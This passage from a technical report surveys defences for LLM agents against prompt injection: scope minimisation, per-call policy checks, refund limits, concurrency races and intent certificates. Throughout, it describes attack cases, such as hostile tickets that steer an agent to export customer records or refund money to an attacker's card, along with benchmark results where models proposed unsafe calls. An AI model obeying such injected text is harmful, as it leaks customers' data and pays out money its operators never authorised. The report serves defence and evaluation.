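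### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

Agents do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases. It is safer to remove unnecessary permissions before the agent chooses a tool.

In a large service, working out which permissions are unnecessary is difficult to do by hand. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the process for agents that use services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent submits a plan listing the functions it intends to call, and MiniScope finds the least costly set of OAuth scopes that permits them all:

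minimise Σᵥ cost(v) · xᵥ

Here xᵥ is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of functions the scope permits. For every planned call, the selected set must include at least one scope that allows it. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the smallest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, the scopes provide more than one way to authorise each of 24 of the 37 functions.

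MiniScope starts with no permissions and asks the user before granting any. It then checks each call and attaches the real credential only if the call is within the granted scopes, so the agent never holds it. The calculations and checks added 1–6% to running time. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes instead, the models often chose scopes that were too broad. In tasks across several applications, the scopes chosen by Qwen3 allowed an average of 2.19 times as many functions as MiniScope's.

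Zhu and colleagues also found six excessive configurations among the connectors for ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features but requested scopes covering 50 functions, when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

If an injected instruction needs an export permission that the user has not granted, MiniScope stops the call or asks the user to approve the new scope. It does not stop a call to a permitted function with different values, so a refund to an attacker's card would pass if the user had already granted permission for refunds. It also covers only single agents.

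MiniScope also compares scopes by the functions they permit, which can hide large differences in the data they reach. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. Both permit the same functions, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent. It would do the same with "read my orders" and "read every customer's orders" if both used the same function. Similarly, its cost formula counts an export of 200,000 records as one function, the same as reading one order.

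Two different sets of scopes may also tie for the formula's lowest value. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its solution is unique. If one set exposes addresses and the other exposes payment details, the shop cannot use the formula to choose the less harmful one.

The Model Context Protocol also organises access around scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. The protocol also requires servers to recognise that a broad scope can include narrower ones. These rules help a server decide whether a token permits a type of action, but they do not establish whose order the agent should read or why.

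*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes the same gap in OAuth scopes in general. If the shop's scopes don't distinguish between customers, its functions and database have to keep each customer's orders separate.

### How many records one ticket can reach

If the model follows every injected instruction, one hostile ticket can expose all 200,000 records through the service account. A narrower credential, delegated by a customer, limits the agent to that customer's record.

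Staff need something in between, because customers forget order numbers or write from unfamiliar addresses. Suppose the search function returns at most five customer records, and the order system allows three searches per ticket. If the agent has no export function or other way to read records, one ticket can expose at most 15 records.

| Access while handling one ticket | Records within reach | Hostile tickets needed to copy all 200,000 records |
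|---|---|---|
| Service account with export | 200,000 | 1 |
| Manager's delegated credential with export | 200,000 | 1 |
| Staff credential with three searches of up to five customers | 15 | At least 13,334 |
| One customer's delegated credential | 1 | Impossible with that credential |

At the shop's normal volume, 13,334 tickets would take more than 13 days to arrive, even if every ticket were hostile and no search returned the same customer twice. The limit reduces the possible loss from one ticket by a factor of about 13,000. By comparison, moving from the average low-cost model to the average flagship in Mellafe Zuvic's tests reduced the attempt rate by a factor of about three.

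The order system has to enforce the search limit and take the ticket number from ordinary code, because a model that supplied the number itself could avoid the limit by naming another ticket. Search results should also contain only what is needed to identify a customer, such as a name and town, because 15 full records expose much more than 15 names and towns.

A limit on the number of records protects the whole customer list better than it protects any one person, because an attacker looking for a particular customer's address may need only one search. Staff sometimes have good reason to search more than three times, so the shop needs a way for an employee to extend the limit that text in a ticket can't trigger.

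### When the requester's own rights are broad

Limiting the agent's credential to the requester's rights would have stopped most of the unauthorised reads in the wrong-requester cases described earlier. The patient in Quarkslab's case, the traveller who asked Tenable's agent for other people's bookings and the stranger who emailed Sharbat's replica had no right to the records they received. To prevent the free trip in Tenable's case, the credential or the function also has to limit which booking fields the customer can change.

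Delegation does not help if the system identifies the wrong person, as in the attacks with false sender addresses. Account recovery, which Meta's tool provided, is especially difficult because people use it when they cannot log in, so the system has no session to identify them by.

Delegation also doesn't prevent wrong-purpose failures when the requester has broad rights, as the ServiceNow attack showed. A hostile ticket can still cause the agent to run a full export using the shop manager's own credential.

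The shop can reduce this risk by splitting the manager's work into two sessions, one that handles tickets without permission to export and one that exports records without reading customer-written text. Refunds are harder to separate from tickets because an employee may need to read a complaint and refund the order in the same session. Even the narrowest credential that allows this work would also allow an injected request to refund that order.

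## Checking each call and its values before it runs

A refund call contains an order number, an amount and a destination. A credential that permits refunds usually permits any combination of these values, so they need a separate check. In a policy check, ordinary code outside the model examines each proposed call and allows or denies it by fixed rules.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

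Developers give an agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that states what type of value each field takes. If the export tool is not on the list, the model cannot call it. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating and distinguishes it from per-call authorisation, which decides whether a particular call, with its actual values, may run for this person in this session.

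A schema checks only the form of a call, not whether the call is authorised. It would reject a refund whose amount is a word but accept a refund of $480 to a stranger's account, because the amount is a number and the account identifier is well formed. If no other code checks the call, the model in effect approves its own refund request.

Capability gating cannot solve this for the shop. Staff need refunds, so the refund tool has to stay on the list.

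### What three frameworks check by default

Developers often use a framework to pass the model's calls to the tools. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None had a default check that compares a call's actual values with a policy and refuses the call if they fail.

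| Framework | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the input has the right form | Whether the values are permitted; callbacks can observe a call but are not a dependable veto |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are permitted; an unknown tool name produces a "not found" result for the model, not a security alert |
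| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the scope of a restricted key | Whether the amount, customer, payment and redirect address are right for this transaction |

Mellafe Zuvic also demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed output, in place of a manipulated model's, containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change in a mock merchant system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result. Using a fixed output makes the test repeatable but cannot show how often a model would make such a call. The 27-model comparison described earlier measured that separately.

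The audit covers public code at fixed versions. It excludes the server that Stripe runs for remote agents, which may have further checks. It does not report a formal vulnerability in any of the frameworks, which seems right because a general framework cannot include every shop's refund rules, and a developer can add them. The danger is that an agent will still work perfectly well in testing if the developer never adds them.

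LangGraph's default had not changed by the end of August. *Delegation Without Trust* tested version 1.2.10 with a script in place of the model, and calls outside the agent's task still went through. It also inspected CrewAI and AutoGen and found no built-in limits in either framework. The paper's two researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that adds such limits, but their result agrees with the earlier audit.

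According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, as of November 2026 developers have to add human review of tool calls themselves and name the tools it covers. Since LangChain 1.3.3, they can also add an optional test that uses a call's values to determine whether a person must review the call.

These later sources do not cover LlamaIndex or the Stripe toolkit, so the evidence for those is from June. According to an undated description by Stripe, the restricted key controls what the toolkit's tools may do, which is consistent with the audit. An agent with payment tools could plausibly also read text from strangers. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement*, on its developer blog, uses the example of an agent that handles refund requests sent by email.

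### How ScopeGate decides

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own policy check, sits between the model and the tools. It receives the proposed call, along with context from the application that the model cannot alter, and goes through five stages:

1. **Tool scope.** If the policy does not list the tool, ScopeGate denies the call. This covers misspelled names and tools that the model discovered for itself.
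2. **Permitted values.** The policy can give a list of permitted values for a field, such as the accounts that may receive a payout. A value outside the list means denial.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** An idempotency key is a label for one operation, which lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and pay only once. If a tool requires a key and the trusted context has none, ScopeGate denies the call.
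5. **Default deny.** Only a call that has passed every earlier stage may run. Any error in the check itself also counts as a denial.

For a payment tool that requires a key, the whole decision is:

allow ⇔ tool ∈ P and args[k] ∈ A_k for every restricted field k and a is finite and 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling and the key is present

Here P is the set of tools in the policy, A_k is the list of permitted values for field k, and a is the amount.

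The second stage checks only the fields the policy restricts. If the shop lists the permitted currencies but doesn't restrict the destination, every destination passes. Default deny blocks any tool the shop forgets to list, but it doesn't check fields the shop forgets to restrict. The fourth stage checks only that a key is present, so the payment system still has to recognise a repeat.

A company can run the check inside its application, in a separate process beside it, or at a gateway that all calls pass through. Mellafe Zuvic tested only the first arrangement. Each arrangement protects the company only if there is no other way to reach the tools.

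### Why the model must not write the rules

In the payout demonstration, the policy listed one verified account. Injected text could change the account in the proposed call but not the policy's list, so ScopeGate denied the call. If the model had been able to add accounts to the list, the same injected text could have changed both.

Mellafe Zuvic says no part of a policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, at any stage, whether someone is drafting the rules in advance, starting a session or refreshing the data. The policy must also stay the same for the whole conversation.

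The shop could break this rule by accident. Suppose its refund check accepts any card in the customer's profile, and a developer later gives the agent a tool for updating profiles. A hostile ticket could then lead the agent to add the attacker's card and refund an order to it. Both calls would pass, even though nobody changed the policy. The check should instead read the card from the original payment record, which the agent cannot edit.

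Another advantage of keeping rules outside the model is that they apply whatever caused a bad call. ScopeGate would deny the same payout if someone had tampered with the model's training so that a trigger phrase produced it.

### What the tests found

The first test consisted of 48 fixed attempts to get a forbidden call past ScopeGate. Some disguised a value with different capitals, invisible characters or look-alike letters. Others used the wrong data type, altered the tool's name, gave strange amounts or left out the idempotency key. ScopeGate allowed none of them.

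In the second test, another model, GLM-5.2, played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed calls and two produced harmless ones, which ScopeGate allowed. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test with two models.

Most of the disguises had little chance against an exact list, because a disguised account number is not on it. The fixed attempts were more useful for finding mistakes in the code. They revealed a serious one in an earlier prototype, which let through a refund whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Every ordinary comparison with this value is false, so a check that denies refunds greater than the ceiling lets it pass. The current version rejects it by requiring the amount to be finite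 and within the range.

*Concordat* (2026), which describes software for running agents within budgets, reports a similar mistake. One version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving another agent a negative share. In both cases the rule looked right when stated in words, but its programmer had not considered a particular input.

The ScopeGate tests used only mocked payments, and Mellafe Zuvic both wrote the control and chose the attacks. The results are good evidence that the code applies its rules, but ten legitimate calls are too few to predict how often the check would obstruct honest customers at a shop with 1,000 tickets a day.

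### A $480 refund on an $80 order

A fixed list works for a merchant's payout accounts because a merchant has only a few. But the right destination for a refund depends on the order, and the right amount changes after a partial refund, so the shop's check has to look up the order each time.

Suppose a customer paid $80 by card and opens a ticket about the order. Text in the ticket leads the agent to propose a refund of $480 to a new account. The shop's ceiling for a single refund is $500, so a ceiling alone would let this pass. Four further rules use the shop's own records, where o is the order, a the amount, d the destination and L a daily limit:

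1. Ownership: owner(o) = the account that opened the ticket
2. Amount: 0 < a ≤ paid(o) − refunded(o)
3. Payment method: d = the method that paid for o
4. Cumulative limit: total refunded to d today + a ≤ L

With L set at $200 and no earlier refunds, the proposed call fares as follows.

| Rule | What the records contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The ticket's author placed the order | Pass |
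| Amount | $80 paid − $0 refunded = $80 available | Fail: $480 is too much |
| Payment method | The customer's card | Fail: the new account did not pay |
| Cumulative limit | $0 + $480 = $480 | Fail: the limit is $200 |

A working system would stop at the first failure, but each rule guards against a different attack. If an attacker reduced the amount to $80, the payment method rule would still deny the refund. If the attacker kept the $480 but named the original card, the amount rule would deny it. If the ticket gave another customer's order number, the ownership rule would deny the refund even if the amount and card were right for that order.

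The step in the amount rule that subtracts earlier refunds is easy to leave out. If the shop has already refunded $30 of an $80 order, only $50 remains. A rule that compared each refund with the original price would accept another $80, and the customer would receive $110 in total.

For the payment method, the shop can go further and remove the destination from the refund function. The function would take only an order number and an amount, and ordinary code would find the card used for the order, so the model wouldn't choose where the money goes. Some honest customers will have closed the card they paid with, so an employee needs a separate screen for entering a new one.

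The shop also has to decide what happens when a call fails a check. In the framework by Kaul and colleagues, a rule can permit an action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest answer applies. A person's approval satisfies a required review but cannot overturn a denial by the authorisation system. The shop should deny a refund on somebody else's order, but it might only require a review when a regular customer goes over the daily limit.

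### Fifty refunds of $100

Suppose an attacker opens 50 tickets, and each leads the agent to refund $100 to the same card. If the limit is $100 per refund, every call passes and the shop pays out $5,000. Lowering the limit to $50 would only double the number of tickets the attacker needs for the same sum, and it would block many legitimate refunds.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) distinguishes rules that need only the current call from rules that also need a record of what has already happened. The ceiling is the first kind, and a limit per destination is the second. With a limit of $200 a day for each card, only the first two refunds pass and the other 48 fail.

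An attacker could spread the refunds over 25 cards and receive $5,000 again. The payment-method rule makes this harder, because each card must have paid for orders worth as much as its refunds. The attacker could then only get back what they had paid, while keeping the goods. A limit on the shop's total automatic refunds would cap the loss however many cards the attacker used. But an attacker could deliberately use up the limit and delay honest customers' refunds, so the shop should send any refunds over the limit to an employee instead of refusing them.

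A running total can also fail when checks run at the same time. Suppose the card has received $100 today and two copies of the agent each propose another $100. Both checks read a total of $100, and both refunds pass because each would bring the total to exactly $200. The card ends up receiving $300. If all 50 tickets arrived together, every check might read a total of zero.

Peng and Wu call this stale authorisation and measured it with scripted database operations, without a language model. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that could cover 50. About 80 went through when the system checked the budget and paid in separate steps, compared with exactly 50 when it combined the check and the payment.

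A good policy language does not solve this by itself. One of the failing versions used Cedar, an established policy engine, which evaluated the rule correctly but used a total that was already out of date. In a simulated purchasing task, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit kept users within their daily cost limit because a single component both checked the limit and charged purchases against it. But one team's budget was overspent in every run, because the decision about that budget was made in a separate step before the purchase.

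The shop can put the check and the new total in one database transaction, so that a second refund to the same card waits for the first. Even one lock covering every refund would be fast enough, since the shop receives only 1,000 tickets a day. In Peng and Wu's tests, such a lock allowed about 53 operations a second when each took an extra 10 milliseconds.

Another company processes the card payment, outside the shop's database. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the amount, sending the payment with an idempotency key, and then confirming or releasing the reservation depending on the outcome, but they leave the design and testing to future work. Refunds that employees issue through other screens must update the same total, or the limit will not count them.

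Running totals can also interfere with a person's decision. In LangChain, the optional test that decides whether a call needs review runs again after the reviewer has answered. If the test no longer requires review, LangChain ignores the answer, even a rejection, and runs the tool. Suppose the shop's test requires review whenever a card has passed its daily limit. If an employee rejected a refund just after midnight, when the total had reset, the shop would pay it anyway.

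### Rules about order and state

Some rules require the agent to take certain steps before it makes a call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for writing and enforcing such rules. Agent-C records every call with its values and result, and rules can refer to this record as well as to facts in the company's database.

The basic form for a rule about the sequence of tool calls is Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂). It means that whenever the agent calls tool P under condition φ₁, it must already have called tool P′ under condition φ₂. If P reads a customer's order, for example, P′ is a function that finds a customer by email address. The rule requires that the function found someone, and that the order exists and belongs to that person. An agent breaks the rule if it reads the order without first identifying a customer, or if it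 identifies one customer and then opens another's order.

The rule is only as reliable as that identification. In this benchmark, the customer's email address is enough to find them, and a stranger may know that address.

In Kamath and colleagues' refund example, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. The store's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still attempted the PayPal refund. Agent-C compared the destination with the payment record and blocked the call, and the agent then passed the case to an employee.

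Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record, then translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. A program called a solver checks whether the agent could still satisfy every rule. If not, Agent-C rejects the call before it runs and has the model generate another. With open models, it can return to an earlier point in the output and continue from there, which uses fewer tokens than restarting the call.

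Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 hostile retail cases, in which the customer wanted something the policy forbade. Agent-C reduced the share of trials in which the agent carried out the harmful action from 29.4% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 3.9% to zero for GPT-5. The share of ordinary retail tasks completed within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5. However, the checks slowed an agent running on Qwen3-32B from an average of 333 seconds per ordinary task to 480.

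In these tests, the attack came from the customer, not from text hidden in a document. This matters little for the result, because Agent-C examines the call and not the words that led to it. The zero is also not very surprising, since the system rejects every call that breaks a written rule. It is still uncertain whether the written rules match the policy.

The refund rule accepts any destination whose name contains "gift_card". Under the policy, the gift card must already exist, but this condition does not check that it exists or belongs to the customer. Another rule or the refund function would have to check both.

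Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data while it checks a call. Two agents refunding to the same card would violate that assumption, so a cumulative limit written in Agent-C would still need the kind of protection Peng and Wu describe.

Writing rules in logic takes skill, and Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into them. An agent using the translated rules scored the same on ordinary tasks as one using rules written by hand. Having a model translate the policy breaks Mellafe Zuvic's principle, because the model helps to draft the policy. It is still much less risky than letting a model set rules while it reads tickets, provided no attacker can write to the policy document. But a mistake in the translation would apply to every call, so a person who understands the notation should read the rules before the shop relies on them.

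### Valid refunds that nobody requested

Suppose an employee asks only for a summary of the ticket about the $80 order, and text in the ticket leads the agent to refund the order. The order belongs to the ticket's author, the full $80 is available, the money goes to the original card, and the day's total is well below the limit. The refund passes all four rules, so the customer gets the money back and keeps the goods.

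This is another wrong-purpose failure. Stricter rules about amounts and destinations would not prevent it, because most $80 refunds to the original card are legitimate and the shop has to keep allowing them.

ScopeGate also can't check free text the way it can check an account number, because there is no list of permitted replies to customers. A reply sent to the right person can still contain another customer's address.

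*AgentCap* (2026) adds checks on where a call's values came from and whether the policy forbids combining the call with an earlier action in the session. The agent also has to declare a purpose that the policy allows for that tool, which prevents it from getting permission for one purpose and using it for another. But injected text can influence the declared purpose, as with the stated purposes discussed earlier, and the shop has to allow "customer refund" as a purpose if the agent is to pay any refunds.

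## Limiting calls to what the user asked for

To refuse the $80 refund that nobody requested, a system has to compare each call with what the employee asked for. It can create a temporary permission for each request, based only on the requester's own message, and test every call against both that permission and the shop's fixed rules.

### How an intent certificate works

Zhu and Wang call this temporary permission an intent certificate. A gateway, which is a server that every call must pass through, issues the certificate and enforces it. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to summarise ticket 812. The gateway works as follows:

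1. **Trusted message.** The gateway reads the request only from the message that the logged-in employee sent. The agent's earlier answers and its long-term memory count as untrusted, just as tickets and tool results do.
2. **Classification.** Fixed rules, a language model or both assign the request to one or more classes, such as read, summarise, update, delete or export. An unclear request goes into a class called "unknown". Here the classes are read and summarise.
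3. **Bounds.** The certificate records which resources the request covers and the largest effect it allows. In this case it covers ticket 812 and its order, and allows no changes or exports. It also names the employee and the session and has an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it for other work.
4. **Filtered tool list.** The gateway takes the tools that static policy allows and removes those the request does not justify. The model can see the function for reading an order, but not the ones for refunds and exports.
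5. **Check on the call.** The gateway compares each proposed call with the certificate before anything runs.

The last step is necessary because the model may name a tool that is not on its list, or call a listed tool with values outside the request. A call is consistent with certificate C when it meets four conditions:

Consistent(C, t, x, ê) ⇔ Class(t) ⊆ I⁺ and Class(t) ∩ I⁻ = ∅ and B_R(x) = 1 and B_E(ê) = 1

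Here t is the tool, x is the set of values in the call, and ê is a cautious estimate of the call's effect. I⁺ contains the classes that the certificate allows, and I⁻ contains those it denies. B_R tests the call against the bounds on resources, and B_E tests it against the bounds on effects. The injected refund fails the first condition because paying out money is neither reading nor summarising.

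The gateway denies a call or asks the employee to clarify the request if the call is inconsistent with that request or if the gateway cannot put a limit on the call's effect. A consistent call may run immediately only if the risk is low and confidence in the classification is high. Otherwise, the gateway saves the call as a draft or asks for confirmation.

Filtering the list of tools prevents far fewer unsafe calls than the final check does. Zhu and Wang gave three models 54 attack tasks each. The models proposed unsafe calls in 50% to 93% of tasks with the full list of tools, and in 44% to 70% with the filtered list. The final check then stopped all of these unsafe calls.

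### An attachment that asks for an export

Suppose a shop manager, who may export records, asks the agent to summarise a document that a customer attached to a ticket. The document contains an instruction to export all records. Zhu and Wang use this example. The certificate comes from the manager's message alone, so it covers only reading and summarising. If the model follows the document and proposes an export, the call fails because the certificate does not include the export class, even though the manager's own credential would have allowed it.

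This protection does not depend on the model noticing the attack. But it covers only calls, so the document could still lead the agent to write a false summary.

The outcome changes if the manager asks the agent to export the customers in whichever region the document names. The certificate must then include an export, and the customer's text supplies one of its values, the region. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that attacks on the details of an allowed action require a further defence that tracks where each value came from.

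### What still holds if the certificate is wrong

Every call must pass both the certificate check and the static policy check, so a mistaken or manipulated certificate cannot let the agent do anything static policy forbids. But it can let through an export that static policy allows and a prompt injection caused.

Keeping the agent within the request requires two further conditions. Let the subscript C mark the limits in the certificate and u the limits in a correct, independently written reading of the request:

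1. The certificate is no broader than the correct reading: I_C⁺ ⊆ I_u⁺, I_C⁻ ⊇ I_u⁻, and any call or effect within the certificate's bounds is also within the correct ones.
2. The real effect of each call is no greater than the gateway's estimate: e_real ≤ ê.

The second condition can fail without any attack. If a developer changed the shop's order-reading function so that it also reopened closed tickets, the gateway would keep treating the function as harmless until someone updated the function's description.

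The first condition is harder to meet because language models are poor at setting exact bounds. On 55 test requests, the three models identified the right class of action 73% to 85% of the time but the right resources only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B also marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a model's recommendation as advice, and the gateway overrides it for high-risk tools.

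### What the tests of certificates found

In the first large test, Zhu and Wang ran 176 synthetic tasks without a language model and wrote the correct certificates themselves. There were 102 legitimate tasks and 74 attacks or ambiguous requests. Without certificates, all 74 either exposed a high-risk tool that the request did not justify or led the system to accept an action outside the request, while with certificates none did. No unsafe action took effect in either condition, because the underlying software, OpenPort, already held risky changes for review. The test is good evidence that the gateway enforces a correct certificate, but it does not measure how often real certificates would be correct.

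In the second test, language models wrote the certificates and planned the actions. Three models each attempted 34 tasks three times, making 306 trials, of which 198 involved attacks or ambiguous requests. The system completed no unsafe action in any of them, but in 40 trials it accepted a draft that went beyond the request. The rate of such acceptances, called unsafe accepted authority, ranged from 9.09% for Llama-3.3-70B to 27.27% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The attack had inflated an amount in 24 of the 40 trials and disguised a deletion as the creation of a record in the other 16.

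A draft changes nothing until someone approves it, but it takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead them.

The absence of unsafe executions is less impressive because the system also completed none of the 108 legitimate trials without review. It produced a usable draft in 36 of them. Another 67 failed because the model's call was malformed, and the other five ended in a request for clarification or an unrecognised action. Zhu and Wang did not run the same models through OpenPort without certificates, so the test cannot show how much the certificates contributed.

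Zhu and Wang also examined whether stricter certificates would have removed the 40 unsafe drafts. They standardised the field names, required explicit bounds and rescored the recorded trials. Checking the bounds cut the unsafe drafts to 15, and a stricter version of the gateway's check cut them to zero. But usable drafts for legitimate requests fell from 36 to 15, or from 33% of those trials to 14%. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after studying the failures, so the rules might not work as well on new attacks.

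Certificates appear to be much better at blocking a kind of action than at limiting its values. In a smaller test with 12 tasks, the system blocked the action or asked for clarification in all six prompt-injection trials, but accepted a draft in all three trials with an inflated amount. The shop could rely on a certificate to prevent refunds when an employee asks only for a summary. When an employee asks for a refund, the order system should set the limits on its amount and destination.

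### Who writes the limits, and when they can widen

A certificate stays fixed until the gateway issues another. Other systems differ in who writes the limits and whether they can change during a task.

Muruaga, whose rule for passing tasks between agents appeared earlier, has the person or system that starts a session declare the session's intent in advance. The declaration lists the permitted resources and actions, and any resources the agent must never touch. It can narrow the agent's scope but never widen it, and neither the agent nor anything the agent reads can change the declaration. A company can start in a mode that only logs violations, but only strict mode blocks them.

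In the AgentDojo test described earlier, in which Muruaga inserted the attacker's calls directly, 18 attacks succeeded despite all the system's checks. Of these, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's task, mostly creating a calendar event. The system checks the type of action but not its values, so it would not distinguish a $40 refund from a $90 refund on the same order. In a separate test on InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks that did harm directly, without stealing data, got through for this reason.

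In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a language model reads only the user's request and the approved tool descriptions, then writes a list of permitted calls. For each sensitive value, the list specifies either the exact value from the request or the tool whose output must supply it. The list also limits how many times each permission to change something can be used. Ordinary code checks calls against the list. For a request to refund $40 on order 4417, the list would contain one refund call with that order number and amount. The code would reject a $90 refund, a refund on order 5120 or a second $40 refund.

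These limits on values account for nearly half of the protection. When Li and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without any defence, 24.0% with the check on values removed, and 5.1% with the full system.

If the agent needs a call that is not on the list, ToolFence sends the request and a description of the missing permission to a separate model. If that model grants the permission, the agent must propose the call again, and the code checks it.

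*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) also has a model write the first set of rules from the user's task. After each tool result, a model may propose new rules, which a solver compares with the old ones. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones refused, Progent applies them automatically. If they would allow more, the operator can have a person review each change, refuse all such changes or accept them all.

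| System | Who writes the limits | When they can widen | Result under attack | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent certificates, from Zhu and Wang | Rules or a model, from the user's message | Only with a new certificate | No unsafe action completed in 198 trials, but 40 unsafe drafts | No legitimate trial completed without review |
| Session intent, from Muruaga | Whoever starts the session | Never during the session | Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation of records from 90.5% to 12.1% | 8.6 points fewer tasks completed if a simulated person approved held actions, 13.9 if nobody did |
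| ToolFence, from Li and colleagues | A model that sees only the request and tool descriptions | When a separate model grants a missing permission | Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to 0% | 2.0 points fewer tasks completed; 1.63 times the running time |
| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | A model, from the request and later from tool results | When the operator's chosen approver agrees | Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | 6% of rule changes needed approval |

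The percentages do not rank the systems, because the researchers used different models and attacks. Muruaga's undefended rates are high partly because the attacker did not have to persuade the model to make the call. In the only direct comparison available, Muruaga ran an earlier version of Progent with handwritten rules. Both systems stopped every attack in the settings available, and their task completion rates were within two percentage points of each other. The comparison did not use Progent's model-written rules or its solver, so it does not test how well Progent derives limits from a request.

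### Vague requests

All these systems need a request precise enough to turn into limits. "Refund $40 on order 4417" is easy to translate, but an employee with a long queue is more likely to write "deal with this ticket". A narrow interpretation of that request blocks the refund the employee expected, while a broad one permits most of what an attacker could ask for in a ticket.

Surapani and colleagues consider this one of the hardest problems in the field. The limits must be simple enough for an ordinary user to check and exact enough for code to enforce. They describe three approaches, none of which has formal guarantees yet. The system can show the user a readable version of the permission to accept or narrow, which takes the user's time. The company can approve templates in advance for common tasks, which is somewhat less flexible. Researchers could develop a formal way to translate everyday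 language into permissions, but this would require advances in language understanding and policy theory.

Templates suit the shop because most of its 1,000 daily tickets are about a few problems. A "late parcel" template could allow the agent to read one order and reply, while a "damaged item" template could also allow one refund on that order. The employee would have to choose the template, because if the agent chose it after reading the ticket, a customer could get refund permission by writing about damage.

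A system can also use past choices to fill gaps in a request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems that ask users for their preferences or predict them from context. One of these, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and passes any call those rules do not approve to an assistant that can consult the user. A preference such as "always ask before refunding more than $50" could work well, because it applies to every ticket and the employee sets it in advance. A predicted preference is riskier, because approving the last 20 refunds does not mean the employee asked for the next one.

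### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Some clear requests do not specify the actions they require. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, Progent allows the agent only to find that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model therefore proposes letting the agent read emails and post on Slack, and the approver accepts. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow so that it can post only to the user.

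One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model that writes the rules follows this instruction, it proposes letting the agent send email. The solver identifies the change as an expansion of the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

The solver can establish that a change would widen the rules, but not whether they should be widened. The to-do list and the hostile email are both text the agent has read that calls for new permissions, but the user asked the agent to follow only the list. An operator who refuses every expansion blocks the to-do list along with the attack, while one who accepts every expansion allows both. The safety of the design therefore depends on the approver whenever a task needs more permission than it began with.

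*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver prevents this from going unnoticed. The paper also objects that Progent checks only tool calls and does not address attacks on the agent's text output. Certificates and ToolFence have the same limitation.

Zhu and Wang handle such tasks by splitting them. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the first certificate allows the agent only to search and show the results. The gateway issues a second certificate for deletion after the user picks a particular record. Text in the records can influence which duplicates the agent finds, but it cannot authorise a deletion. This works well when the user is present, but it prevents the agent from finishing the job overnight.

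Refusing to widen permissions at all means the agent completes fewer tasks. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's ability to grant missing permissions, attack success barely changed, from 5.1% to 4.8%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence.

Granting permissions during a task can fail when an attack makes the harmful action look like a necessary step in the user's task. AgentLAB, another benchmark, contains attacks that do this by spreading their instructions across several records. Against ToolFence, these attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. Li and colleagues report that the reviewing model may approve overly broad permissions in such cases. The attacks were prepared against a different model and did not adapt to ToolFence,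 so an attacker who studied the defence might succeed more often.

### Long conversations

A permission that suits the start of a conversation may be dangerous later. An employee might ask for a refund on one ticket and then have the agent summarise the next ten. If the refund permission remained in force, text in any of those tickets could try to use it. In Zhu and Wang's design, a certificate can expire in three ways:

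Expired(C) ⇔ t_now > τ_C or turns(C) > n_C or the permitted action is complete

Here τ_C is a time limit and n_C is the maximum number of turns in the conversation. For refunds, ending the permission when the action is complete is the most useful of the three, because a hostile ticket could arrive within seconds of a legitimate refund. ToolFence gets a similar result by allowing a single use. It also treats the agent's memory as data, so an approval saved there does not carry over to the next task.

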